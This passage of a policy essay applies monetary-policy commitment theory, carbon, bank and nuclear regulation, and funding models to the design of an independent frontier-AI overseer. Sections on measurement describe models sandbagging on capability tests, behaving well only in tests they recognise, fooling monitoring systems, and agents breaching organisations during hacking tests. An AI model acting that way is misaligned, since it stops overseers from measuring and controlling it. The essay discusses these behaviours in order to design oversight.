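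All these remedies assume that the government will leave the arrangement alone. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021), Rogoff recalls that referees of his original paper called an independent central bank a veil that the government could strip away whenever it liked. He answers that independence creates obstacles to interference, and that these may be enough. Since 2016, 35 changes to central bank laws have increased independence and 7 have reduced it, according to a count cited in a survey by Eijffinger and de Haan (IMFS, 2026). An American AI overseer would have less protection, because after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members without changing any law.

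Rogoff also warns that a firmer commitment leaves less room to respond to surprises. Milton Friedman wanted the US Constitution to set a fixed growth rate for the money supply, but later changes in how people make payments would have made that rule a mistake. A law that made today's tests for AI models permanent could become a mistake much sooner.

### An AI version with invented numbers

In an illustrative example, a developer is building a model that will be worth 60 units to society. The expected harm is 5 if the developer spends 10 on safety during development, and 50 if it doesn't. The developer earns more than 10 from a release, and the harm falls on other people.

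| | Value | Expected harm | Safety spending | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with safety work | 60 | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| Release without safety work | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Refusal without safety work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The government announces that it will refuse any model whose developer skipped the safety work. The developer skips it anyway and presents the finished model. Approving the model now would give society 10 and refusing it would give nothing, so the government approves it. The developer expected this and skipped the work to save money, which leaves society with 10 when it could have had 45.

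Now suppose an overseer makes the decision and counts harm at 1.5 times its real size. It would refuse the unsafe model, which it values at 60 − 75 = −15, and approve the safe one, which it values at 60 − 7.5 = 52.5. The developer therefore spends the 10 to make the model safe, and society gets 45. If the developer believes the overseer, the overseer never has to refuse anything.

The overseer could be more or less cautious than this. With any weight between 1.2 and 12, it would approve the safe model and refuse the unsafe one. With a lower weight it would approve both. With a higher one it would refuse both, and the developer would again have no reason to spend anything on safety.

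Rogoff's trade-off also applies. Suppose another model is worth 60 but carries an expected harm of 45 that no safety work can reduce. Releasing it would benefit society by 15, but the cautious overseer would count the harm as 67.5 and refuse to approve it.

### When the government needs no help

The problem disappears if the unsafe model is dangerous enough. If the expected harm were 70 instead of 50, releasing the model would leave society worse off by 10, so any government that knew the facts would block it. The developer would have to do the safety work, and an ordinary minister could enforce the promise as well as an independent commission. Time inconsistency affects models that are harmful but still worth having once they exist, so it does not support a case for independence based on catastrophe.

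Even if the harm is 50, the government could send the model back. If the developer can still do the safety work for 10 after the model is finished, society gets 45 minus the loss from the delay. That is better than immediate approval unless the loss exceeds 35. The argument for a specially cautious overseer therefore holds only if the developer must do the safety work early, as when removing dangerous material from the training data, or if delay is very harmful, perhaps because a foreign rival is close behind.

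If safety work has to happen early, the government can require it early. Kydland and Prescott note that people build on the flood plain because no law forbids it. The examiners Wills proposes could serve a similar purpose to such a law by insisting on safety work during training. The government would then rarely be tempted to approve a finished model that was unsafe. This strengthens the case for continuous supervision, whether or not the supervisors are independent.

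Liability could also encourage developers to do the safety work, without any threat from officials. The work reduces expected harm by 45, so a developer that had to pay for more than about 22 percent of the harm would save more than 10 in expected damages by doing it. But a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so liability would be weakest for the largest risks.

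Reputation might also be enough to make governments keep their promises. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found that repeated dealings between a government and the public can partly replace formal rules. In the AI example, society loses 10 when the government refuses one unsafe model, but gains 35 if the refusal convinces developers to make their next model safe. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they release new ones often, so a government could earn a reputation for firmness quickly. It would have less reason to do so if it cared little about what happened after the next election. Similarly, in Barro and Gordon's example, inflation is closer to the bad outcome when policymakers give less weight to the future.

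### Three other reasons why promises fail

People who want to insulate an AI overseer from politics often also worry about changes of government, short electoral horizons and lobbying. These are real problems, but they differ from time inconsistency, and a cautious overseer is not always the right solution.

A new government may break its predecessor's promise because it wants a different policy. Kydland and Prescott contrast time inconsistency, the problem they study, with earlier work by Robert Pollak, in which plans changed because each generation had different preferences. With time inconsistency, the same public is better off if the government keeps its promise. After an election, however, the new majority may have voted to break it. Long terms for commissioners would then protect the old policy against the wishes of the voters who rejected it.

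A government focused on the next election may approve a model that it should refuse even after the fact. Suppose the expected harm is 70, but most of it would occur in ten years. A minister who faces an election in two years might count only 20 and approve the model. An official with a long term in office has more reason to count all 70. That official wouldn't need to dislike harm more than the public does, as in Rogoff's proposal, because the public's own values justify a refusal.

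Lobbying works because a model release brings a large profit to one company, while the risk is spread over millions of people who have little reason to organise. Companies may also gain influence as they grow. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) cites a paper by Steven Callander that describes regulation of a new industry as a race between policymakers learning what to do and the industry building political power. Members of an independent commission would not need campaign donations, but companies could still lobby them or offer them jobs later.

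### The AI commitments that governments and companies have dropped

In 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, as he had promised during the campaign. The reversal came from a change of government, since Trump had never supported the commitment. A statute would have been harder to undo. But even an independent agency would have struggled to keep reporting rules that rested only on an executive order.

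The Trump administration's changes to the US AI Safety Institute had the same cause. Wallsten writes that the government dismantled and repurposed the institute in less than two years, which he takes as evidence that bodies inside government are politically fragile. "Dismantled" is a little strong, because the institute's successor still tests models. Protecting its leaders from removal and giving it its own budget might have helped the institute keep its original purpose. These protections would also have prevented a newly elected president from changing a policy he had openly opposed.

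Anthropic's reversal in February 2026 is closer to time inconsistency. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a categorical pledge not to train models above certain levels of capability without proven safeguards. According to Wallsten, the new version provides for a delay only if Anthropic is the leading developer and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant. The company cited competition as a reason it could not keep the original pledge.

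The same company made the promise and abandoned it when keeping it became burdensome, without a change of owner or new voters. But rivalry explains the decision better than the model of inflation does. Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had paused alone while its competitors continued, so it needed a rule that bound them too. An official inside Anthropic who was especially worried about harm could have enforced the pledge but not removed that disadvantage. The new conditions also resemble an escape clause, which Rogoff thinks sensible for unforeseen events. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions apply.

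The EU has come closest to the problem the theory describes. Its AI Act set deadlines for companies whose systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. As the first deadline approached, the EU postponed the requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies that took the law seriously had spent money sooner than they needed to, which left them worse off than those that had expected a delay and waited. Companies may now doubt the new dates as well. But the delay has other possible explanations. A new European Parliament had taken office since the Act passed, and the European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

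None of these cases involves a government that threatened to refuse an unsafe model and then approved it. American officials have never had a general power to refuse one, so we can't tell from the record how often they would give in.

### Whether independence really lowers inflation

Monetary policy offers far more evidence. If the theory is right, taking control of interest rates away from politicians should reduce inflation without reducing average output. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, with about the same growth and unemployment. The inflation figures cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, a textbook chart of the results.

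They also found little sign that output varied more under independent central banks, although Rogoff's theory suggests it should when shocks are large. Debelle and Fischer found deeper recessions in countries with independent central banks, which fits his theory better.

Sixteen countries is a small sample, and early results for poorer countries were mixed. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Garriga and Rodriguez (2019) used yearly data on 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013. They scored each central bank's legal independence from 0 to 1, based on factors such as who appoints the governor and how much the bank may lend to the government. Compared with low independence, high independence was associated with inflation about 1 percentage point lower in autocracies and 6 points lower in full democracies. The study controlled for exchange-rate policy, political instability and inflation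 abroad, and used statistical methods meant to address the possibility that low inflation leads to independence.

These benefits take time to appear. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, which covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, finds that large reforms reach their full effect only after ten years, and that reforms have more effect in countries that haven't reversed earlier ones. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) also finds a much larger effect in the long run than in the short run. If an AI overseer needed ten years to become credible, that would be too late for most of the decisions its supporters have in mind.

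*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) covers 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000. Inflation was higher and more volatile under governors appointed for political reasons, and forecasters expected those governors to respond more weakly to inflation. Short-term interest rates also fell after governments announced political appointments. This is good evidence that appointments matter even where the law stays the same.

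It is harder to show that independence itself causes low inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports the objection that these studies may have found only the immediate cause, because a country whose voters hate inflation may both create an independent central bank and elect politicians who keep prices stable. It also notes doubts about how researchers score laws for central bank independence, and about samples that mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, because central banks behave quite differently under the two.

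The Mercatus Center also objects that the Fed has been less independent in practice than its legal score suggests, and that the Bank of Japan was far more independent before 1998 than the law implied. If so, Japan's long record of stable prices is evidence against the legal measures, but it doesn't show that independence is useless.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that making central banks more independent reduced inflation mainly in countries with moderate limits on politicians' power. Where those limits were already strong, as in Britain, inflation was low before the reform and had little room to fall. Where they were very weak, politicians could ignore the new law. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, but this did little to restrain the government's later monetary policy. Garriga and Rodriguez find a wider effect, including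 in autocracies. Acemoglu and colleagues warn against strong conclusions, because countries choose when to reform, often as part of a larger plan. In Argentina, for example, inflation began falling before the central bank became independent.

Rogoff is more confident. He accepts that cheap Chinese imports and computers helped to lower inflation, but thinks the timing of its fall in different countries shows that central bank independence contributed most. Overall, independence probably does help to lower inflation, though probably by less than the simple comparisons suggest.

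Acemoglu and colleagues also found a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one way of pleasing their supporters may use another. Colombia's central bank became independent in 1991, and inflation fell while government spending rose. Later in the decade President Ernesto Samper, who was trying to survive a scandal over drug money in his campaign, raised public employees' pay substantially. A president who could no longer approve a favoured AI model might similarly help its developer with government contracts or quicker permits for data centres. The overseer could still keep a dangerous model off the market, but the developer would have more money to build the next one.

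### A central bank for carbon

Time inconsistency also occurs outside monetary policy. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives taxes and bank regulation as examples. Climate policy is a particularly useful comparison for AI because economists have been proposing independent carbon authorities for more than twenty years. Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash made an early case for one in 2003.

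Suppose a government promises a high carbon tax so that companies will build wind farms. The tax makes electricity from coal and gas more expensive, which raises the price a wind farm can charge. But a wind farm costs a lot to build and little to run, so once it exists, it will keep producing electricity even if its owners never recover their investment. The government can then cut the tax to lower people's bills without losing the electricity. Investors who expect the government to do this won't build. An authority that controlled the tax and didn't need to win elections could make the promise more believable.

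In some ways, carbon emissions suit oversight by an independent authority better than AI does. Governments can estimate emissions in tonnes, and a carbon tax is a single number that an authority could adjust, much as a central bank adjusts an interest rate. Investments in cutting emissions also last for decades, so a company has to trust future governments to keep today's promises.

Even so, no major economy seems to have given an independent agency full control of its carbon tax. The tax raises the cost of heating and driving, and politicians have been unwilling to let unelected officials decide how much people should pay. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee recommends limits on emissions, but ministers set them with Parliament's approval. If ministers choose a different limit, they have to publish their reasons.

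An independent authority also can't protect a policy that the legislature decides to abolish. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, but a new government that had campaigned against it persuaded Parliament to repeal it in 2014. Having independent officials set the price every year would not have prevented the repeal.

An AI law could copy the British arrangement by making ministers publish their reasons when they approve a model against the advice of protected experts. This wouldn't solve the time-inconsistency problem in the worked example, because the minister could truthfully say that releasing the unsafe model benefits society by 10. It would help more with short horizons and lobbying, because a minister would have to publicly defend approving a model with an expected harm of 70 and a value of 60.

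## Whether AI safety can be given a target like 2% inflation

A promise is easier to enforce when outsiders can check whether the government has kept it. An inflation target easily meets Tucker's condition that legislators be able to monitor whether an agency is meeting its goal. Without a comparable goal for AI safety, an overseer could be careless for years before anyone could prove it, and one that did its job carefully would have little evidence to show a hostile president.

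### What the 2 percent target does

The Bank of England is responsible for meeting the government's 2 percent inflation target, but the Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures inflation. Each month the ONS collects around 180,000 prices of about 700 goods and services, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation and the 2% target*. The Bank can't easily fake the result, because businesses set the prices and the ONS calculates the inflation rate from them.

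The Bank can also influence inflation by changing interest rates. Its Monetary Policy Committee announces a rate decision eight times a year, and a change can take 18 to 24 months to have its full effect, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary policy*. A governor with an eight-year term is therefore still in office when the results of most decisions appear.

Together, these features let anyone see when the Bank has missed its target. In *Annual report 2026*, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), acknowledged that inflation was 1.7 percent in September 2024 but 3.8 percent in each month from July to September 2025. The later figure was far enough above the target that he had to explain the miss in a public letter.

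When inflation misses the target, the public can't tell from the miss alone whether the Bank made a mistake. A jump in energy prices can raise inflation and reduce output at the same time, and such shocks have become much more frequent since the committee's early years, according to *The MPC's remit and trade-off management* (Harrison and Waldron, 2026). Harrison and Waldron read the committee's instructions as a flexible target, which leaves it to judge how quickly to bring inflation back down. But any dispute over a miss at least starts from an agreed number. In *Getting the right directions*, Taylor, who sits on the committee, credits the target with giving members a shared goal and the public a clear yardstick.

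### How long a clean record would have to be

An AI overseer's most important job is to prevent disasters that may never have happened before. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year under a competent overseer and 2 percent under a careless one, and at first nobody has any idea which kind they have. A quiet year is slightly more likely under the competent overseer, so each one shifts the odds in its favour by 0.99/0.98, or about 1 percent. After n quiet years the odds are:

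(0.99/0.98)ⁿ to 1

After ten quiet years, the odds that the overseer is competent are only 1.11 to 1, a probability of 53 percent. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 295 quiet years.

The difference matters a great deal, though it is hard to detect. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 39 percent under the competent overseer and 64 percent under the careless one.

The number of years depends on how far apart the two risks are:

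| Lower yearly risk | Higher yearly risk | Quiet years for 20-to-1 odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 2,990 |
| 1% | 2% | about 295 |
| 1% | 5% | about 73 |
| 1% | 10% | about 31 |
| 1% | 20% | about 14 |

A clean record can therefore rule out gross incompetence within a few decades, but it can't distinguish a good overseer from a mediocre one. One catastrophe would also be weak evidence, since it would only double the odds that the overseer was careless, although an inquiry into its causes might reveal much more.

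Even 295 years is optimistic, because the calculation assumes the risk stays constant and depends only on the overseer. But developers replace their models within months, and a quiet decade might be due to careful developers or luck.

Counting near misses would distinguish the competent overseer from the careless one much faster. Suppose there are on average ten a year under the competent overseer and twenty under the careless one, and that one in 1,000 turns into a catastrophe. The yearly risks are still about 1 and 2 percent. But if near misses happen independently of one another, a year with exactly ten of them is e¹⁰/2¹⁰, or about 21.5, times as likely under the competent overseer. This works only if someone counts every near miss and knows roughly how often one leads to disaster.

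### Capability scores and incident counts

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The figure was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The ONS would have a similar problem if its price index became unreliable whenever inflation passed 4 percent.

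METR does resemble the ONS in one respect, in that it measures systems that other organisations build. But scores can depend heavily on the test's set-up. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation on the day OpenAI began releasing the model in September, reports two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used features designed by OpenAI. If a law had set a threshold of 80 percent, the choice of software would have decided whether the model crossed it.

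Even a perfect capability score wouldn't measure safety. A model that can work alone for a week might be a better programmer, a better hacker or both, and the danger also depends on its safeguards and who can use it. The overseer also couldn't steer the score towards a target, as the Bank steers inflation, unless the public wanted a ceiling on what models can do.

Incident counts come closer to what the public cares about, but it isn't obvious what to count. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents had taken part, so an official tally could record one incident or 700. Counts can also miss incidents that are disclosed late. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating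 back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so a count published in June would have missed any breaches that had happened by then.

The 72-hour reporting rule in the FRONTIER Act would reduce delays. But a rise in reports might mean that AI had become more dangerous, that more people were using it, or that companies had become more honest.

### An index that tightens the rules

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a more ambitious plan for models that developers use internally. It borrows from international rules that let regulators make banks build up extra capital when credit is growing unusually fast. A government coordinator would use a "Capability Surge Index" to help decide when to require stronger safeguards, such as cutting a model off from other networks, slowing its deployment or ordering more audits. The coordinator would relax the requirements in calmer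 periods.

The index would mainly track how quickly a measure called effective compute-at-risk was growing at the most important developers. For each model, this is:

compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the effective computing power used in training. Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system so far.

Because these scores are relative, the index could stay flat during the kind of surge it is meant to detect. Suppose this year's most autonomous model has a compute figure of 100, an autonomy score of 1 and a reach of 0.5, which multiply to 50. Next year's model has the same compute and reach but can work unaided for a week instead of a day. It is now the most autonomous model, so it also scores 1 for autonomy, and the result is still 50. The plan has two other inputs that might reveal the change: how fast models are improving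 on standard tests, and whether they have crossed preset danger thresholds.

Two further measures would help decide how strict the safeguards should be for a particular model. One is a score for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. The other counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make it misbehave, with more weight for testers who are independent and have better access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 1,000, but the same hours through an ordinary public connection count as 200. This weighting gives developers a reason to grant testers more access.

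Mehta expects companies to try to game these figures, as banks did by choosing assumptions that made their risks look smaller. Banking regulators responded by requiring a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. Mehta would have AI developers publish both their own figure and a standard one, so that outsiders could see the gap.

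Nobody has tested the plan, and Mehta acknowledges the objection that its ratios could give false assurance. An auditor can check a bank's accounts because they have to balance, but no accounting rule makes it possible to check a model's autonomy score in the same way. The index is more convincing as a prompt for discussion, which is how Mehta intends it. The coordinator would have to respond to it publicly but could still decide that a surge was harmless.

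### What happens to the work nobody measures

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) why a partial measure can be worse than none. If an employer can measure only one of a worker's two tasks, a bonus for that task makes the worker shift effort to it from the other. If the other task is essential, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which encourages teachers to neglect the pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

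Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 days to spend. It can prepare a model for the official biological-weapons test or search for dangers that no test covers. Each kind of work prevents harm equal to ten times the square root of the days spent on it, so each extra day achieves less than the one before. If the team splits its time evenly, it prevents about 71 units of harm in each area, for a total of 141. If the law rewards only the test result, the team spends all 100 days on the test and prevents 100 units. This is 41 percent more harm prevented in the area the test measures, but 29 percent less overall.

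If Congress judged an AI overseer by the number of reported incidents, the overseer would be tempted to improve its record by asking companies fewer questions. The Bank of England can't improve its inflation record this way because a separate body, the Office for National Statistics, measures inflation.

An AI model may behave differently during a test, whereas a loaf of bread costs the same whether or not the ONS is collecting prices. Mehta cites 2024 papers by van der Weij and colleagues and by Meinke and colleagues as evidence that frontier models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognise, which researchers call sandbagging.

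Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 5 percent of real tasks, but recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.5 percent. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise, but no closer to 5 percent. If the next model recognises 98 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1 percent, and the developer can report a fivefold improvement even though the model is just as dangerous in use. Testers would need some evidence from ordinary use, such as logs of real tasks.

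### Financial stability without a single number

Central banks already oversee financial stability without a numerical target. In an April 2026 speech, *Central bank independence – in need of further thinking*, Bailey says that no single number can capture financial stability. He thinks this makes delegating financial stability to a central bank a less robust contract than delegating monetary policy.

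The lack of a numerical target makes rules easier to lobby against. Financial stability depends on many rules that cost particular firms money. Each rule can look unnecessary on its own even if the set is essential, so companies can attack them one at a time. Bailey has found that lobbying grows as memories of the last crisis fade, and that rules for individual firms attract the most direct challenges. An AI developer could similarly argue, often plausibly, that one more test or one more week of delay makes no difference.

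Bailey proposes to anchor both monetary policy and financial stability in the value of money. Monetary policy protects what a pound can buy, and financial stability ensures that a pound in one bank account is worth the same as a pound in any other. He leaves open whether this covers enough of the financial system. The nearest equivalent for AI might be control, meaning that a developer knows where its models are running and can stop them. Control would be easier to check than "safety", but it doesn't cover customers who misuse a model that is working as its developer intended.

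Tucker thinks bank supervision failed almost everywhere before 2008 largely because its objectives were muddled. In *Microprudential versus Macroprudential Supervision* (2015), he proposes a "standard for resilience" based on three things: how often society will tolerate a crisis, how losses spread through the financial system, and how often large shocks occur. Experts can study the second and third, but elected politicians should decide the first.

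Suppose politicians will accept one banking crisis a century. Past losses suggest that banks lose 9 percent of their loans in a once-a-century shock, and researchers estimate that failures spreading between banks would add another 2 percent. Banks would then need capital worth at least 11 percent of their loans. An examiner can check today whether a bank has that much capital, but it would take centuries of counting crises to learn much about whether they were that rare.

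Banks can still meet such a ratio while hiding risks, so Tucker wants supervisors to look beyond it. If a bank's managers are so reckless that it has no reasonable prospect of staying resilient, the supervisor should be able to restrict it or revoke its licence. This answers part of Holmström and Milgrom's problem, because someone is watching the work that the ratio doesn't measure. In *The Design and Governance of Financial Stability Regimes*, Tucker (2016) rejects the idea that adding rules can keep up with firms that find ways around them, but warns that relying on officials' judgement instead increases the risk of arbitrary power.

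Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often an AI safeguard will fail in a way that matters, or how far the damage would spread. A law could still require AI developers to withstand particular shocks, as stress tests require of banks, without an estimate of how likely those shocks are.

### How nuclear regulators arrived at their numbers

Nuclear regulators went further and put numbers on the risk itself, but it took them decades. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define the term. Until 1975 there was no method for calculating the overall risk of an ordinary American reactor, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Regulators imagined certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about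 them, and required several layers of protection in case one layer failed, without directly addressing how safe a reactor had to be.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's expert advisory committee recommended numerical safety goals, and in 1980 it proposed a trial set. One goal limited large-scale melting of a reactor's fuel to once in 10,000 years of operation. Others limited the risk to people living nearby and to society as a whole. The committee said that setting these limits was mainly a social and political task. It used coal as a comparison, and thought that pollution from coal plants killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of coal for such a comparison.

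The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its final safety goals in 1986. Under one of them, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident.

The NRC can't check such figures by counting disasters. A fleet of 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a meltdown, would have one about once a century. That is the 1 percent risk in the earlier calculation, and proving that it wasn't 2 percent would take about 295 years. The NRC has also used "zero reactor accidents" as a performance measure, according to an NRC voting record (2000). If an accident means a meltdown, the 100-reactor fleet would meet that measure in 99 years out of 100, and a fleet twice as dangerous would meet it in 98.

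Engineers get around this by calculating the risk from the rates of smaller failures that happen often enough to measure. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, its backup generators then fail 1 time in 100, and its batteries run out before repairs are finished 1 time in 5. The yearly chance of all three is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 1 in 10,000.

It would be hard to do the same for AI. Generators of the same type work much the same from year to year, but a new AI model can make last year's failure rates irrelevant. The failures may also be connected, since a model that has learned to fool one monitoring system may fool the others. Even for reactors, the advisory committee doubted that anyone could confidently show a risk far below 1 in 10,000, because of complications such as sabotage and earthquakes. Some of the worst AI risks involve sabotage by intelligent people who adapt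 to each new defence.

A president can also put pressure on a regulator's standards. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned to stop requiring companies to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". The plan followed an executive order that criticised the existing approach as unscientific, although the NRC upheld the underlying science. Congress could make an AI standard harder to weaken by writing its main requirements into law.

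### What an AI law could copy now

Congress could adopt Tucker's resilience standard and the early nuclear regulators' pessimistic assumptions now, but it should leave a numerical limit on catastrophic risk for later. For example, the law could require each frontier developer to be able to shut down every copy of a model it runs within a fixed time, and to keep the model's weights safe from a team of professional hackers with a stated budget. It could also require that no single employee or monitoring system be the only barrier to a disaster. The overseer would assume that a new model was at least as dangerous as the developer's previous one unless there was strong evidence otherwise. A low score on a dangerous-capability test wouldn't be enough, because the model might have done badly on purpose.

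A body separate from the overseer should run the tests and publish the results, as the ONS does for inflation. The overseer would then have less opportunity to make its own record look better. In the United States, a body that only tests and publishes would also have a better chance of keeping its members' protection from removal after *Slaughter*.

Reports of near misses would also help, as long as nobody rewarded the overseer for a low count. Researchers might eventually get from them the failure rates needed to set numerical goals. Until then, the overseer could publish something like Mehta's index and explain its response whenever the index rose sharply.

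Tests like these would produce useful evidence much sooner than a count of catastrophes. Suppose the testing body orders an unannounced shutdown drill at each of five developers every month. Within seven months it would have the results of the first 32 drills. If all 32 succeed, that outcome is about 20 times as likely with a failure rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 10. The testers would learn less about a model that cooperated only because it recognised the drill, so they would also need to examine what happened whenever staff had to stop a model during ordinary work.

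## Who would pay for the overseer

Shutdown drills, independent tests and teams of examiners cost money, and whoever provides the money can threaten to withhold it. Lumiere would charge frontier developers so that Congress could not make this threat, and names the Fed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) as models. These agencies are funded quite differently: the FDIC charges banks premiums for insuring their deposits, the OCC charges banks for supervising them, and the Fed gets most of its income from interest.

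### How a central bank earns its income

Suppose the Fed creates $1,000 and uses it to buy a government bond that pays 4 percent. The seller's bank swaps the $1,000 for banknotes, which end up in people's wallets and pay no interest. The Fed collects $40 a year on the bond, and this income is called seigniorage. If the Fed spends $5 on staff and printing notes, it hands the other $35 to the Treasury.

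At the end of June 2026 the Fed had issued $2.4 trillion in banknotes and held $6.6 trillion in government and mortgage securities, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the first half of the year it earned $84.8 billion in interest and paid out $65.4 billion, mostly to banks on the balances they hold at the Fed. Its operating expenses were $5.5 billion.

An AI overseer doesn't issue money, so it can't fund itself as the Fed does. The closest substitute would be an endowment. If Congress gave the overseer $12.5 billion of government bonds paying 4 percent, it would receive $500 million a year. But a later Congress could take the bonds back. Congress took money even from the Fed in 2015, using $19.3 billion of its surplus to help pay for roads.

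### How the Fed lost money and kept going

The Fed pays interest on the balances that banks hold with it, but not on banknotes. During the pandemic it created balances to buy bonds with low fixed rates. A $1,000 bond yielding 1.5 percent brings in $15 a year. By the summer of 2023 the Fed was paying banks 5.4 percent, so the $1,000 balance behind that bond cost it $54 a year, $39 more than the bond earned.

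The Fed sent the Treasury $109 billion in 2021. It lost $114.6 billion in 2023 and $77.5 billion in 2024, according to Fine Day Radio's *Federal Reserve Cuts Annual Losses to $19.6 Billion in 2025*. Its payments to the Treasury fell close to zero for the first time since 1934, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Fed's Balance Sheet and Quantitative Tightening* notes.

An ordinary agency with losses like these would have had to dismiss staff or ask Congress for help. The Fed kept paying its bills because it can create money. It records the accumulated loss as a "deferred asset", which later profits must cover before it resumes full payments to the Treasury. The total was $235 billion in June 2026, by which time the Fed was profitable again. In a separate report, the Federal Reserve (2026) states that the losses do not affect its ability to set monetary policy or meet its obligations.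 An AI overseer could use the same accounting, but it could not create money to pay its bills.

### The agency that depended on the Fed's earnings

The Fed's losses caused trouble for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders and credit-card companies. To spare the bureau an annual budget vote, Congress told the Fed to transfer whatever the bureau's director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap. The money comes from the Fed's "combined earnings". In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that this phrase means profits after interest costs. On that reading the Fed had nothing to transfer, and Russell Vought, then the bureau's acting director, declined to ask for more.

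Three federal district judges have since rejected this argument, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute*. In December 2025 Amy Berman Jackson ruled that "earnings" means revenue before expenses, and called the government's reading an attempt to "starve" the bureau, Fortune (2025) reported. Edward Davila agreed in March 2026 and warned of "intermittent defunding" whenever the Fed's finances changed, according to Kaplinsky's *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila's Funding Decision To The Ninth Circuit* (2026). On 25 September Ann Aiken ruled the same way in Oregon, and added that Vought had violated the separation of powers by blocking money Congress had authorised.

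Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) defends the government's reading, arguing that Jackson's interpretation is wrong and creates a constitutional problem of its own, because the Constitution requires Congress to authorise spending. But the Office of Legal Counsel deducted only the Fed's interest costs, and Aiken pointed out that a true measure of profit would deduct every expense. Jerome Powell had also testified as Fed chair that the law clearly required the Fed to pay even while it was losing money.

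It is unclear whether a higher court will review the question. Orrick's *CFPB files notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit in funding dispute* (2026) reports that the bureau filed a notice of appeal against Davila's order in May. Mondaq's later account says the bureau has not appealed any of the three decisions, so it may have dropped the case.

The court victories have not restored the bureau's work. In June 2026 an appeals court blocked an attempt to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the bureau's staff (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026), and in November its enforcement was still much reduced (Ballard Spahr, *The CFPB Has Retreated*, 2026). A director whom the president can dismiss also might not want the money. The Fed's accounts show that it transferred nothing to the bureau in the second quarter of 2025, months before the legal opinion.

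An AI law could avoid part of this problem by stating an amount in dollars and making the Treasury pay it automatically. Officials could then no longer block the funding by declining to request it or by reinterpreting a word like "earnings", but they could still leave the money unspent.

### Who can threaten the money

If Congress funded the overseer through yearly appropriations, either house could threaten it by refusing to pass its budget. The president could veto the bill or try to withhold money that Congress had approved. A company that disliked an investigation would need only a few allies on the right committee to put the overseer's funding at risk.

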